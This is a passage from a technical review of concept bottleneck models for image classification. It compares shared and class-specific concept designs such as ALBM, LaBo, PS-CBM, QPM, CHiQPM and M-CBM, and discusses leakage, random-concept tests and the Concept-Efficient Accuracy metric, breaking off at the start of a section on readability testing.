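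ALBM's concepts beat LaBo's by 5.5 points in the shared classifier but by only 1.0 in the class-specific one. Most of the lead therefore appears only when classes can use one another's descriptions, although Zhang and colleagues attribute it to better descriptions of each class.

### Why the shared classifier usually wins

A class-specific classifier is a shared classifier in which every weight between a class and another class's concept is zero. The best shared classifier therefore fits the training images at least as well as the best class-specific one.

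The shared classifier has far more weights than the class-specific one. ALBM describes each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes by 55 attributes, which makes 55,000 descriptions. The class-specific classifier has one weight for each description, while the shared classifier has one for each pair of description and class, or 55 million. It learns them from 16,000 images.

The shared classifier is less flexible than its 55 million weights suggest. Each concept score is a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in CLIP's image vector, so each shared logit is too. The shared classifier can therefore do no more than an ordinary linear classifier with 768,000 weights (768 for each of 1,000 classes) trained directly on that vector. It can almost certainly do as much, because it has 55,000 descriptions to combine. A class-specific logit can combine the text vectors of only 55 descriptions, so it can use at most 55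 dimensions of the 768-dimensional space.

When a class may use only its own concepts, the classifier loses some useful evidence against that class. For example, a class-specific classifier might use "pedals" for bicycles, "fuel tank" for motorbikes and "exhaust pipe" for cars. If a photograph shows a motorbike from behind, with the exhaust pipe visible and the tank hidden, the exhaust pipe affects only the car's logit, so it can't help to decide between a bicycle and a motorbike. A shared classifier can learn that an exhaust pipe counts against "bicycle".

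The restriction limits what the classifier can express only when there are three or more classes. With two classes, the prediction depends on the difference between their logits, which includes every concept on both lists, each with its own weight.

With so few training images per class, the shared classifier can fit chance patterns that don't hold in new images, which may explain why the restriction sometimes helped. LaBo's design may also explain why its average accuracy loss was smaller. Yang and colleagues set the starting weights higher for each class's own phrases, so their shared classifier begins partway towards a class-specific one. Their normalisation also keeps every weight positive, so an exhaust pipe can count against "bicycle" only by counting more for other classes.

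### Adding classes without training images

The benefit that Zhang and colleagues claim for their class-specific lists, besides better explanations, is that ALBM can recognise classes it never saw in training. The lists line up by attribute, so every trained class has a weight for colour, a weight for size and so on. For a new class, the language model writes the descriptions, and ALBM averages the existing weights:

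*v*(new, *j*) = Σᵧ *a*ᵧ*v*ᵧⱼ

The numbers *a*ᵧ are positive, add up to 1, and are larger for classes whose names CLIP places near the new class's name. A shared classifier has no weights for the new class's phrases, so it would need training images. The transfer depends on the common attribute list as well as on restricting each class to its own phrases. LaBo's phrases can also be restricted this way, but they don't correspond from one class to another, so there would be no matching weights to average.

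Zhang and colleagues trained ALBM on some classes of each dataset and tested it on the others. On ImageNet, accuracy was 75.0% for the trained classes and 73.9% for the unseen ones. The drop was much larger on CUB, from 91.9% for trained classes to 27.8% for unseen ones, and on Flowers102, from 91.7% to 32.4%. CLIP reaches 60.1% on the same unseen CUB classes and 82.7% on the same unseen Flowers102 classes by comparing each image with the class names.

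Most of the accuracy on unseen classes comes from CLIP and the new descriptions rather than the transferred weights. Averaged over nine datasets, accuracy on these classes is 55.2% when all descriptions have equal weight and 57.5% with the transferred weights. On the trained classes, learning the weights adds 19.8 points.

### Whether the lost accuracy came from spurious cues

A spurious cue is a feature that tends to accompany a class without being part of it. Zhang and colleagues noticed that ALBM did worse than LaBo on aircraft and food, suspected that LaBo was benefiting from such cues, and ran the controlled comparison to check. But the comparison can't show whether spurious cues explain the difference, because a classifier that can also use other classes' concepts will usually be more accurate whether those concepts are spurious or sound. For example, "jungle" on the parrot's list might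 help a shared classifier recognise a tiger from its background. The same classifier would also recognise a motorbike more easily by using "exhaust pipe" from the car's list, which is a legitimate cue because motorbikes have exhaust pipes.

Their case study, the source of the Boeing phrases quoted earlier, covers eight randomly chosen classes. LaBo's top phrases for the black-footed albatross include "lays 4-5 eggs per clutch", although an albatross lays only one, and those for the carnation include "classic symbol of mother's day". These are poor reasons for a decision about a photograph, but the case study doesn't measure how much accuracy depends on them. Measuring that would require deleting the suspect phrases and testing the classifier again.

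The case study doesn't isolate the effect of the restriction either, because ALBM and LaBo use different phrases. Some of ALBM's phrases are no better than LaBo's. For example, one of its top phrases for the Boeing 727-200 begins "a variant of the Boeing 727 series", which is little more than the class's name. CLIP may match this phrase to the photograph without detecting any visible feature that a reader could check.

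Photographs of objects outside their usual surroundings, such as tigers in a car park, would make a better test. If the shared classifier's lead comes from backgrounds, it should shrink or vanish on these photographs. Zhang and colleagues did not run this test. Choi and Lim found that ImageNet models are less accurate when the typical background is weak, which makes the spurious-cue explanation plausible, but they studied ordinary classifiers.

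*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) describes how irrelevant concepts can raise accuracy for a reason unrelated to backgrounds. Most bottlenecks compute a logit as a weighted sum of concept scores, although the true relation is often nonlinear. Correlated concepts can compensate for the resulting errors, so training may select a concept unrelated to the class because it reduces those errors. A shared pool offers many more concepts that could do this than a class's own short list.

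### Leakage and random concepts

The extra accuracy may also come from leakage, the hidden information in concept scores mentioned earlier. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes task leakage, where a score holds more information about the class than the true concept does, from inter-concept leakage, where the extra information is about other concepts. *CBM-Bench* (2026) measures task leakage for concept *i* as

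max(0, [*I*(*c*ᵢ, *y*) − *I*(*c*ᵢ\*, *y*)] / *H*(*y*))

where *c*ᵢ is the predicted score, *c*ᵢ\* is the true label, *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the class, and *I* is the amount by which knowing the concept reduces that uncertainty.

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of eagles, bats, cats and dogs. Knowing whether an animal has wings removes half the uncertainty about its class. Now suppose a network's "wings" score is always 0.9 for eagles, 0.8 for bats, 0.2 for cats and 0.1 for dogs. The score separates winged from wingless animals perfectly, but its exact value also identifies the class and so removes all the uncertainty. The leakage is the difference, 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

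With enough concepts, a classifier can be accurate even if the concepts' names are meaningless. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaced GPT-3's descriptions of birds with random strings of one to five English words. With 512 of these strings, a linear classifier on CLIP's scores identified the 200 species in CUB as accurately as with GPT-3's descriptions. Reducing the number to 256 made little difference, but with 64 the random strings were much less accurate than the descriptions. The version of CLIP they used represents an image as a vector of 512 numbers. Yan and colleagues suggest that the vectors for random strings are nearly perpendicular to one another, so that 512 scores preserve almost all the information in the image vector.

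Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a general result of this kind. Take any linear function of an image vector with *d* numbers, and let **w** be its weights. The best linear function of *k* random concept scores approximates it with an expected squared error of at most

*λ*(1 − *k*/*d*)‖**w**‖²

for *k* below *d*, where *λ* is the largest variance of the image vectors in any direction. Once *k* reaches *d*, the error is zero.

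For example, suppose an image is represented by two numbers, (*z*₁, *z*₂), and the logit for "cat" is *z*₁ + *z*₂. Let the concepts be two irrelevant words, "gravel" with the direction (1, 2) and "invoice" with the direction (3, 1). Their scores are *z*₁ + 2*z*₂ and 3*z*₁ + *z*₂. Adding 0.4 times the first to 0.2 times the second gives exactly *z*₁ + *z*₂. The bottleneck then recognises cats as well as the original classifier, even though it explains its predictions using only "gravel" and "invoice".

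The shared version of ALBM has 55,000 concepts for ImageNet and only 768 dimensions, so it could match an ordinary linear classifier even if every description were gibberish. Its accuracy of 76.5% is therefore no evidence that the descriptions matter. With 55 random concepts, the error bound is only 7% lower than with none, so the theorem guarantees very little. The class-specific accuracy of 70.0% is thus better evidence for the descriptions, though running the same classifier on random descriptions would be a more direct test.

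Wang and Paschke (2026) ran such a test on a related design in *Concept Flow Models*. Their classifier sorts an image down a tree, for example from "animal" to "domesticated" to "cat", and each branching point has its own concepts. A class's score depends mainly on the concepts along its path, so similar classes share some concepts. They compared the tree with a shared classifier that had the same total number of concepts, then replaced the concepts in both with random dictionary phrases. Accuracy is again in per cent.

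| Dataset (total concepts) | Shared, LaBo's concepts | Shared, random phrases | Tree, chosen concepts | Tree, random phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (60) | 90.9 | 89.2 | 91.6 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (200) | 71.0 | 68.5 | 72.3 | 62.0 |
| CUB (400) | 65.1 | 52.2 | 65.7 | 47.1 |
| TinyImageNet (400) | 69.9 | 68.8 | 70.8 | 64.9 |

On CIFAR-10, using meaningful concepts instead of random phrases raises accuracy by 1.7 points in the shared classifier and 15.1 points in the tree. The difference is partly because each of the tree's four branching points gets only a share of the phrases. When each received as many random phrases as the whole shared classifier, the tree and the shared classifier were about equally accurate. With meaningful concepts, the tree also matches LaBo's accuracy, so keeping unrelated classes' concepts separate need not reduce accuracy if related classes can share some.

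Wang and Paschke also found "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" among the concepts that a shared classifier used to recognise a cat. Reading these phrases as background cues would be a mistake, because presumably not every training photograph of a cat included a car. Such a phrase can be useful simply because its direction helps to separate the classes.

The accuracy of a concept bottleneck model (CBM) can depend very little on its particular concepts. In Oikarinen, Das and colleagues' *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), a second run of GPT-3 produced 4,380 concepts for ImageNet instead of 4,523. Accuracy changed only from 71.95% to 71.89%, although the concepts and weights behind individual decisions could be quite different. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies a harsher test by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the classifier.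 The shuffled labels hold no information about the images, so a classifier that depends on their meaning should perform at chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. Label-free CBM leaked a lot of class information in this test because its final layer could extract the class from the continuous concept scores.

### Where the accuracy on CUB comes from

Leakage can also begin earlier, when a network predicts a concept from something other than the concept itself. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, trace this problem to attribute-based recognition, a forerunner of concept bottlenecks, in which classifiers often predicted attributes from accompanying context. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, measure its effect on CUB, the standard benchmark for concept bottlenecks.

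The first classifiers tested received no images, only the concept labels that a person had given each photograph. The best one named the right species for 37.5% of the birds, while the reported accuracy of widely used bottlenecks is above 70%. A network could exceed 37.5% using only these concepts, because a single annotator labelled each photograph and the labels record only whether a concept is present, while a network may detect useful differences of degree. But the gap is too large to attribute to the concepts without further evidence.

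Part of the explanation is that researchers usually train on CUB with concept labels set for each species. They take a majority vote over a species' photographs and give every photograph of that species the same 112 labels. These agree with the labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time, because parts can be hidden and birds of one species can differ. A network can get every species-level label right by recognising the species, without looking for any of the concepts.

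Some of the accuracy also comes from information outside the concept scores. A concept embedding model (CEM) gives each concept a vector as well as a score, and its prediction can use the extra information in the vectors. A CEM trained on species-level labels reached 76.9% accuracy, but a linear classifier given only its scores reached 69.7%. With labels for individual photographs, the accuracies were 67.5% and 52.2%.

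Saralajew and colleagues then limited how much of the image each concept score could depend on. They trained networks on the species-level labels and tested how well a linear classifier could name the species from the concept scores alone.

| Area behind each concept score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
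| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Most of the fall from 72% to 43% probably reflects the loss of information that scores such as "wing colour" had included from elsewhere in the picture. Some of it may have other causes, because the networks differ in more than patch size, and very small patches can't contain a whole shape or pattern. Training the 33-pixel network to predict species and concepts together raised the accuracy of identifying species from the concept scores to 55%, but lowered the accuracy of the concept scores themselves to 70.6%.

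Even the local scores often responded to the wrong part of the bird. With species-level labels, the strongest response was close to the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The species determines all the labels and can be identified from the head, so the network could predict body concepts from the head. Training on labels for individual photographs changed the figures to 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

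The scores can also barely change when the evidence is removed. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part that a concept describes, CEM's score for the concept fell by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its predicted species still changed in 19.4% of cases, and a reader could not tell why from the scores.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage isn't always a fault, because a classifier may need some of it to be accurate when the list of concepts is incomplete. Saralajew and colleagues agree, but want researchers to find out where the extra information comes from before crediting the concepts with the accuracy.

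Giving each class its own list doesn't settle this, because a list controls which scores a class may use but not what those scores respond to. The full version of ALBM adds a learned vector for each attribute to CLIP's image encoder, which then produces separate outputs for colour, size and so on. This raises average accuracy on the trained classes from 74.0% to 77.2%, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to finer visual detail. But they train each output to match the description of the correct class better than the descriptions of other classes, and every photograph of a class has the same target. The CUB networks learned to predict a bird's body from its head under these conditions, so ALBM's "colour" output could also learn any cue that separates the classes. Blurring or recolouring the relevant part of the image would show whether it has.

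## Sharing some concepts and limiting how many each class uses

Besides giving each class its own list of concepts or using one large pool for all classes, a designer can let classes share the concepts they have in common and keep a few of their own. Another option is a small shared pool from which each class's score uses only a handful of concepts.

### Merging phrases that score alike

The Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Model (PS-CBM) of Zhao and colleagues first builds a list of concepts for each class. It selects a few photographs of the class that differ as much as possible and prompts the language model GPT-4o for concepts that describe them. CLIP then scores every concept against the training images. PS-CBM keeps a concept only if its average score on the four best-matching images of its class is above 0.20.

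The next step merges phrases whose scores follow the same pattern. If *a*ⱼ is the column of scores that phrase *j* gets on all the images, the similarity of two phrases is the cosine between their columns:

*Q*ᵢⱼ = (*a*ᵢ · *a*ⱼ) / (‖*a*ᵢ‖ ‖*a*ⱼ‖)

The procedure finds the phrase with the most neighbours above a threshold, keeps it, deletes those neighbours and repeats. Each surviving phrase takes over the classes of the phrases it replaced.

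The threshold is between 0.9996 and 0.9999, which is less strict than it looks. CLIP's scores usually fall in a narrow positive range, so even phrases that rank images in opposite orders have similar columns. If two images score 0.25 and 0.20 for one phrase and 0.20 and 0.25 for another, the cosine similarity between their columns is still 0.976. If the scores are 0.25 and 0.20 for one phrase and 0.25 and 0.21 for the other, the similarity is 0.9997, so the phrases would merge at the lowest threshold but not at the highest.

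Finally, each class keeps at most *K* exclusive concepts, which belong to no other class. On CIFAR-10 with *K* = 1, deer and horses share "hooves", and cars and trucks share "headlights", while "a beak" belongs only to birds. Concepts with identical wording always merge, even when they refer to different things. In the paper's illustration, "a tail" covers airplanes, birds, dogs and horses, so one score has to cover both a tailplane and a horse's tail.

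PS-CBM uses the merged list to label the training images. A concept counts as present in an image if the image's class is on the concept's list and CLIP's score for the phrase is above 0.20. One layer learns to predict these labels from the features of a frozen network, and a sparse linear classifier then predicts the class from the concept scores. Any concept can have a weight for any class in that classifier, although a penalty pushes most weights to zero. Partial sharing therefore determines which concepts exist and how the images are labelled, but does not restrict which concepts can contribute to a class's score.

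### What partial sharing gains

Zhao and colleagues compared independent, globally shared and partially shared concept pools within PS-CBM, and partial sharing gave the highest accuracy. This is consistent with ALBM's results, where classes with access to the whole pool usually did better, because PS-CBM's final classifier also has that access.

They also varied *K*. Accuracy rose sharply when each class could keep one exclusive concept instead of none, and levelled off after two. One explanation is that some classes are hard to tell apart without an exclusive concept. Deer and horses both have hooves, long necks and four legs, so a concept such as "antlers" makes a large difference.

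The jump may have a less welcome explanation in how the concepts are labelled. An exclusive concept is present only in images of one class, so a network that learns to predict it has nearly learned to predict the class. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) found this effect in VLG-CBM, which labels each concept only on images of the classes it was written for. On CUB, VLG-CBM came close to the accuracy of an ordinary network even when one or two concepts accounted for almost all of each decision, whether it used real concepts or random words. When De Santis and colleagues labelled every concept on images of all classes, accuracy fell substantially in both cases. PS-CBM's labels depend on the class in the same way, so some of its exclusive concepts may detect the class rather than the visible parts they are named after.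 Repeating the random-word test on PS-CBM would show how much of the jump comes from such concepts.

Zhao and colleagues compared PS-CBM with eight other bottlenecks on eleven datasets, including birds, aircraft, textures, skin lesions and satellite images. All the methods used CLIP's ResNet-50. The table gives the reported averages for some of them, including Res-CBM, which starts with a small concept set and enlarges it step by step. The CEA score combines accuracy with the number of concepts.

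| Method | Average accuracy | Average number of concepts | Average CEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 72.8% | 7,900 | 51.6 |
| Label-free CBM | 72.9% | 718 | 55.2 |
| Res-CBM | 71.8% | 291 | 56.7 |
| VLG-CBM | 75.2% | 732 | 57.0 |
| Discover-then-Name | 77.3% | 8,192 | 53.4 |
| PS-CBM | 78.3% | 545 | 59.0 |

PS-CBM is more accurate than Discover-then-Name and uses a fifteenth as many concepts. The paper's figures for the individual datasets give somewhat different averages, including 78.4% for PS-CBM, 76.3% for Discover-then-Name and 75.1% for LaBo. PS-CBM ranks first either way, because it has the highest accuracy on all eleven datasets.

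It also beats a linear classifier trained directly on the same CLIP features, for example by 74.0% to 72.6% on ImageNet. This is surprising, since a bottleneck can only pass on information that the features already contain. One likely reason is that the concept layer learns partly from labels produced by a different version of CLIP, ViT-B/16, which is generally stronger than the ResNet-50.

The results also depend on the 0.20 threshold for filtering and labelling. At 0.25, average accuracy fell to 72.7%, and at 0.30 only 145 concepts were left and accuracy was 57.6%.

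### Concept-Efficient Accuracy

Zhao and colleagues propose Concept-Efficient Accuracy (CEA) because accuracy alone ignores how many concepts a person would have to inspect. For a model with *m* concepts and a task with *l* classes,

CEA = accuracy / (log*ₖ* *m*)^β, where *k* = ⌈log₂ *l*⌉.

The number *k* is the fewest yes-or-no concepts that can give every class its own code. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and ten such concepts allow 1,024 codes, so *k* = 10. The exponent *β* sets how heavily the score penalises extra concepts. The paper uses 0.25, which is a fourth root.

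Discover-then-Name has 8,192 concepts and an accuracy of 73.1% on ImageNet. The base-10 logarithm of 8,192 is 3.91, and the fourth root of that logarithm is 1.406, so the method's CEA is 73.1 / 1.406 = 52.0. PS-CBM's accuracy is only 0.9 points higher, but its CEA is 2.6 points higher, at 54.6.

The penalty grows slowly with the number of concepts. If Discover-then-Name kept its accuracy with half the concepts, its CEA would rise by 1 point, and with a tenth of them it would rise by 4. But a 4-point rise in CEA is equivalent to a large gain in accuracy, since a model with 8,192 concepts would need an accuracy of 78.7% to reach the same score. In the table, Res-CBM is 5.5 points less accurate than Discover-then-Name but has the higher CEA. A smaller *β* would reverse that order, and which order is right depends on how much accuracy a user would give up for a shorter dictionary.

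CEA also favours concepts that would be hard to interpret. It equals accuracy when a model has exactly *k* concepts. For ImageNet, this means ten concepts, with each class having a different combination of concepts present or absent. Nearly all ten would have to be present in about half of the classes. "Wheel" and "fur" are too rare for that, so the concepts would be more like arbitrary halves of the class list.

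The theory behind *k* assumes binary concepts, but the classifiers use continuous scores, and one continuous score can separate several classes. A model could therefore have fewer than *k* concepts and a CEA above its accuracy. With only two classes, such as melanoma and ordinary moles, *k* is 1 and CEA is undefined, because there is no logarithm to base 1.

The concept count in CEA covers the whole dictionary, including concepts that don't appear in a given explanation. Discover-then-Name uses the same 8,192 concepts for every task, so all of them count against it even on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Reusing a dictionary across tasks doesn't improve the score, and neither does explaining each decision with five concepts instead of fifty.

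### From class-owned to shared prototypes

Researchers who build classifiers from image parts moved from class-specific to shared concepts some years earlier. ProtoPNet (2019) compares patches of a new image with prototypes, which are stored patches from training images. Each prototype belongs to one class, so the number of prototypes grows in proportion to the number of classes. Five prototypes for each of CUB's 200 bird species would make 1,000, and many would show similar wings and beaks.

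ProtoPShare (2021) merged similar prototypes from different classes. ProtoPool (2022) let classes draw on a common pool from the start, and PIP-Net (2023) connected a common set of prototypes to the classes through sparse weights. In *QPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) reran ProtoPool and PIP-Net on CUB. ProtoPool had 202 prototypes, about one per species, and reached 79.4% accuracy. PIP-Net had 731 and reached 82.0%, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 86.6%. Norrenbrock and colleagues could not reproduce ProtoPool's originally reported accuracy, so the 79.4% figure may be too low.

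Sharing made the sets of prototypes smaller, but each class in ProtoPool uses all 202 prototypes, so the explanations are long. Each class in PIP-Net uses about 12, but with 731 prototypes and 200 species, each prototype is used for only about three species on average. Some have 99% of their activation in a single class, so they detect that class instead of a part that several classes share.

### Five features for each class

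QPM, the Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model, fixes both numbers in advance, usually at 50 features in total and 5 per class. The features are outputs of the network's last layers, and they have no names. QPM starts from an ordinary trained network with 2,048 features, and an optimiser chooses which ones to keep and which classes should use them. Let *s*_d be 1 if the network keeps feature *d*, and let *w*_cd be 1 if class *c* uses it. The optimiser maximises

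Σ_c Σ_d *a*_cd *w*_cd *s*_d − Σ_d Σ_e *r*_de *s*_d *s*_e + Σ_d *b*_d *s*_d

- *a*_cd is the correlation, over the training images, between the activation of feature *d* and the label *c*.
- *r*_de is high if features *d* and *e* correlate with the same classes, so the optimiser avoids keeping near-duplicates.
- *b*_d is higher for features that respond to a small area of the image.

QPM must keep exactly 50 features, assign exactly five to each class, and give no two classes the same five. It then freezes these choices and trains the network further so that the features adapt to the classes that share them.

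All the weights are 1, so a logit is the sum of five feature values. Suppose each class had only two features: wheel and yellow for "school bus", wheel and red for "fire engine", and red and seeds for "strawberry". An image with wheel 3, yellow 1, red 0.2 and seeds 0 would get logits of 4, 3.2 and 0.2. The "school bus" logit is 0.8 higher than the "fire engine" logit, which is the difference between yellow and red, since both sums include the same wheel value.

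Fifty features allow about 2.1 million different sets of five, more than enough for 1,000 classes. On average, each feature serves 20 of the 200 species in CUB and 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet.

Norrenbrock and colleagues use a metric called class-independence to measure how general the features are. They calculate the largest share of each feature's total activation that comes from a single class, average these shares over all features and subtract the result from 1. A feature that responds to a single class scores 0%, and one that responds equally to 20 classes scores 1 − 1/20 = 95%.

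The table gives results for ResNet-50. CHiQPM is the successor to QPM, and "sparse layer only" is a classifier with about five features per class on top of an unchanged network.

| Model | CUB accuracy | ImageNet accuracy | Total features (CUB) | Features per class (CUB) | Class-independence (CUB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.6% | 76.1% | 2,048 | 2,048 | 98.0% |
| Sparse layer only | 78.0% | 58.0% | 809 | 5 | 97.8% |
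| ProtoPool | 79.4% | – | 202 | 202 | 96.9% |
| PIP-Net | 82.0% | – | 731 | 12 | 75.6% |
| QPM | 85.1% | 74.2% | 50 | 5 | 97.0% |
| CHiQPM | 85.3% | 75.3% | 50 | 5 | 94.1% |

Limiting each class to five features lowers ImageNet accuracy by 18 points when the network is unchanged, but by only 1.9 points with QPM. Most of the difference comes from the further training. The SLDD-Model, an earlier design from the same group, chooses its 50 features with the same solver as the sparse layer in the table, then retrains the network, and reaches 72.7%. QPM's more careful selection adds another 1.5 points.

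The retraining also changes the features to suit their new role, so QPM doesn't explain the original network. The features still resemble the originals, with an average correlation of 0.855 between those before and after retraining.

### Making similar classes share more

*CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) aims for more pairs of classes that differ in only one feature. It finds pairs of classes that correlate with the same features and requires a set number of these pairs to share four of their five features. By default, each class is in one such pair on average. The requirement wasn't needed for ImageNet, because with only 50 features for 1,000 classes, enough pairs appeared without it.

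If two species share four of their five features, only the fifth distinguishes them, so ordinary training acts almost entirely on that one. In a small example with typical CUB activations, its gradient was about 4,000 times larger than those of the shared features. The fifth feature might begin as a detector of red eyes, but training pushes it to respond to anything else that identifies the species, so it can become a class detector even in a design that shares features between classes.

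CHiQPM counters this with an extra loss during retraining:

−(average of the correct class's features − average of all other features) / largest feature value

The loss pushes all five features of the correct class up equally and pushes the others down. With it, accuracy on CUB stayed at 85.3%, while the share of features active in an image fell from 39.9% to 22.3%. The features also more closely matched the attributes people had marked in the photographs, raising the alignment score from 3.0 to 3.8.

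CHiQPM's class-independence score of 94.1% is close to ideal, so scoring below QPM isn't a sign of worse sharing. The paper gives 90% as the score of a perfect feature that serves 20 of 200 species, but its own formula gives 95%, because each species has a twentieth of the activation. QPM scores higher partly because its features are slightly active in images where they detect nothing, and the measure counts this as activity spread over many classes. CHiQPM sets these low values to zero with a ReLU. Without the ReLU and the extra loss, its score rises to 96.7%. The measure is good at identifying class detectors like PIP-Net's, but small differences between high scores mean little.

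Shared features also let CHiQPM predict a group of similar classes when it is unsure. It ranks each class's features by their strength in the image and predicts every class that has the same leading features as the top class. On CUB, matching only the strongest feature gives 20.2 species on average, and the group includes the right one 96.5% of the time. Matching the two strongest narrows the group to 4.4 species, which include the right one 93.8% of the time. Matching all five leaves one species, which is right 85.3% of the time.

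Someone still has to work out what each feature means. This is harder on ImageNet, where the roughly 100 classes that share a feature are unlikely to all have a visible part in common. Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge that a feature may detect several unrelated things. They also found an ImageNet feature much of whose activation falls on the same patch of the picture every time. They have not tested the explanations with people.

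The approach can also work without retraining the main network. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) puts a small trainable network between the frozen vision model DINOv2 and a QPM layer. With 50 features and 5 per class, it reached 88.3% accuracy on CUB, compared with 87.9% for a linear classifier on DINOv2's summary of the image. On a dataset of car models, the figures were 94.0% and 91.7%. Using 40 features and 4 per class gave the same accuracy. The CUB photographs were uncropped, unlike those used for the table above, so the results aren't comparable with it. Accuracy rose greatly when the small network had more layers, which again suggests that a tight limit reduces accuracy only slightly as long as the features can adapt to it. The linear classifier has no such layers, so the comparison with it is uneven.

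### Limiting the concepts in each decision

A fixed number of concepts per class suits classes whose images all look similar. ImageNet's pineapple images show both peeled fruit and plants in a field, so the class may need many concepts even if each image needs only a few. De Santis and colleagues therefore limit how many concepts matter in each decision.

Their Mechanistic Concept Bottleneck Model (M-CBM) takes its concepts from a network already trained for the task:

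1. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary from the network's activations on the training images of all classes. De Santis and colleagues discard entries that almost never activate.
2. GPT-4.1 names each entry after comparing ten images that activate it strongly with ten that don't. Entries with nearly identical names merge.
3. GPT-4.1 then marks whether each concept is present in about 1,000 images, half of which activate the entry. The selection draws on many classes, so that a concept doesn't become tied to one.
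4. A new layer learns to predict these marks from the frozen network's features, and a sparse linear classifier predicts the class from the concept scores.

M-CBM predicts from the new layer rather than from the autoencoder's coefficients, as FaCT and Discover-then-Name do, because a name is only a guess about what an entry detects. If GPT-4.1 names an entry "red beak" and the entry also responds to red feet, the new layer at least learns from images marked for red beaks. M-CBM ended up with 278 concepts for CUB, 73 for the skin lesions of ISIC2018 and 2,648 for ImageNet.

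To compare bottlenecks fairly, De Santis and colleagues count the concepts that contribute to a decision. They take the absolute value of each concept's contribution to a class and count how many of the largest are needed to cover 95% of the total. If the contributions are 6, 3, 0.8 and 0.2, the first two cover 90% and the first three cover 98%, so the count is 3. The number of contributing concepts (NCC) is the average count over all images and classes. A stronger penalty on the final layer's weights lowers the NCC.

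The next table compares accuracy at an NCC of 5 with average accuracy over six NCC levels from 5 to 30. For VLG-CBM, it uses the version that labels concepts on all images, which would have taken about 300 days of GPU time on ImageNet. Discover-then-Name uses CLIP's ViT-B/16, the better of the two CLIP networks tested.

| Model | CUB, NCC 5 | CUB, average | ISIC2018, NCC 5 | ISIC2018, average | ImageNet, NCC 5 | ImageNet, average |
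|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 71.1% | 61.4% | 67.6% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Discover-then-Name | 48.1% | 66.2% | 43.9% | 56.1% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
| VLG-CBM, all images | 69.1% | 72.3% | 64.6% | 72.6% | – | – |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 74.2% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 72.2% | 73.6% |
| Ordinary network | 76.7% | | 79.4% | | 76.2% | |

M-CBM loses only 3.0 points on CUB and 4.0 on ImageNet when about five concepts account for each decision. Discover-then-Name depends much more on having many concepts. With CLIP's ResNet-50, it reached 73.1% on ImageNet in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, which did not limit the number of concepts per decision, but only 46.7% here at an NCC of 5. A large general dictionary can support accurate predictions even when no small subset of its concepts is enough for a decision.

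M-CBM has an advantage over Discover-then-Name because its concepts come from a network trained on the same dataset, while CLIP's were learned for general use. Label-free CBM doesn't depend on CLIP's features in this way, but its concepts come from a language model that wasn't given the images. Some of the generated concepts for ISIC2018, such as "warm to the touch", can't be seen in a photograph.

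CHiQPM reaches 75.3% accuracy on ImageNet and M-CBM reaches 72.2%, both starting from a ResNet-50 with an accuracy of about 76%. But CHiQPM retrains the whole network and leaves its features unnamed, while M-CBM trains only the layers on top of the unchanged network and names its concepts. Their limits also differ, because CHiQPM uses exactly five features for each class, while M-CBM's NCC of 5 is an average that leaves out the smallest contributions.

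The random-word test gives a reason to keep the number low. On CUB, M-CBM was more accurate with its real concepts than with random words at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the difference nearly disappeared from about 10 upwards. Accuracy at 20 or 30 concepts per decision is therefore poor evidence that the concepts' meanings matter. Even at low NCC, random words did far better than chance, so a strict limit reduces leakage but doesn't remove it.

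De Santis and colleagues also tested how well the new layer predicts GPT-4.1's marks on test images. On CUB, it ranked an image marked "present" above one marked "absent" 90% of the time, compared with 62% for VLG-CBM, which was tested on its own labels. By this measure, M-CBM's concepts are easier to learn, though GPT-4.1 may also label more consistently than the object detector that VLG-CBM uses.

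None of these limits controls where in the image a concept score comes from. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, address this with EA-CBM, which gives each concept a map over the image and uses the map's average as the score. During training, they mark the correct region for each concept, reward high values inside it and low values outside, and train the model so that disturbing that region lowers the score more than disturbing another part. On six datasets, EA-CBM's concept scores pointed to the correct region more often than those of twelve earlier bottlenecks, beating the best of them by 8.6 to 42.2 percentage points. It still led when only 5% of the training images had concept labels and marked regions, with accuracy within 1.6 points of the fully labelled version.

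## Testing whether concepts are readable and faithful

Even when a concept score comes from the right part of the image, the concept may respond to different things in different images. A concept is readable if people can see what its example images have in common. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes. Neither property implies the other. An explanation that gives the exact contribution of a random direction is faithful, but the direction means nothing to a reader. A concept that marks a wheel in every image is readable but may have no effect on any prediction.

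### Scoring consistency with a second network

Earlier tests of readability compared a concept's heatmap with object parts that people had outlined by hand. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that such outlines miss many of FaCT's concepts. In the collection they examined, nobody had outlined ships' masts, and the outlines of dogs did not separate the blaze on the face. Their C²-score instead uses a second network, the vision model DINOv2, to judge whether a concept marks similar things in different images:

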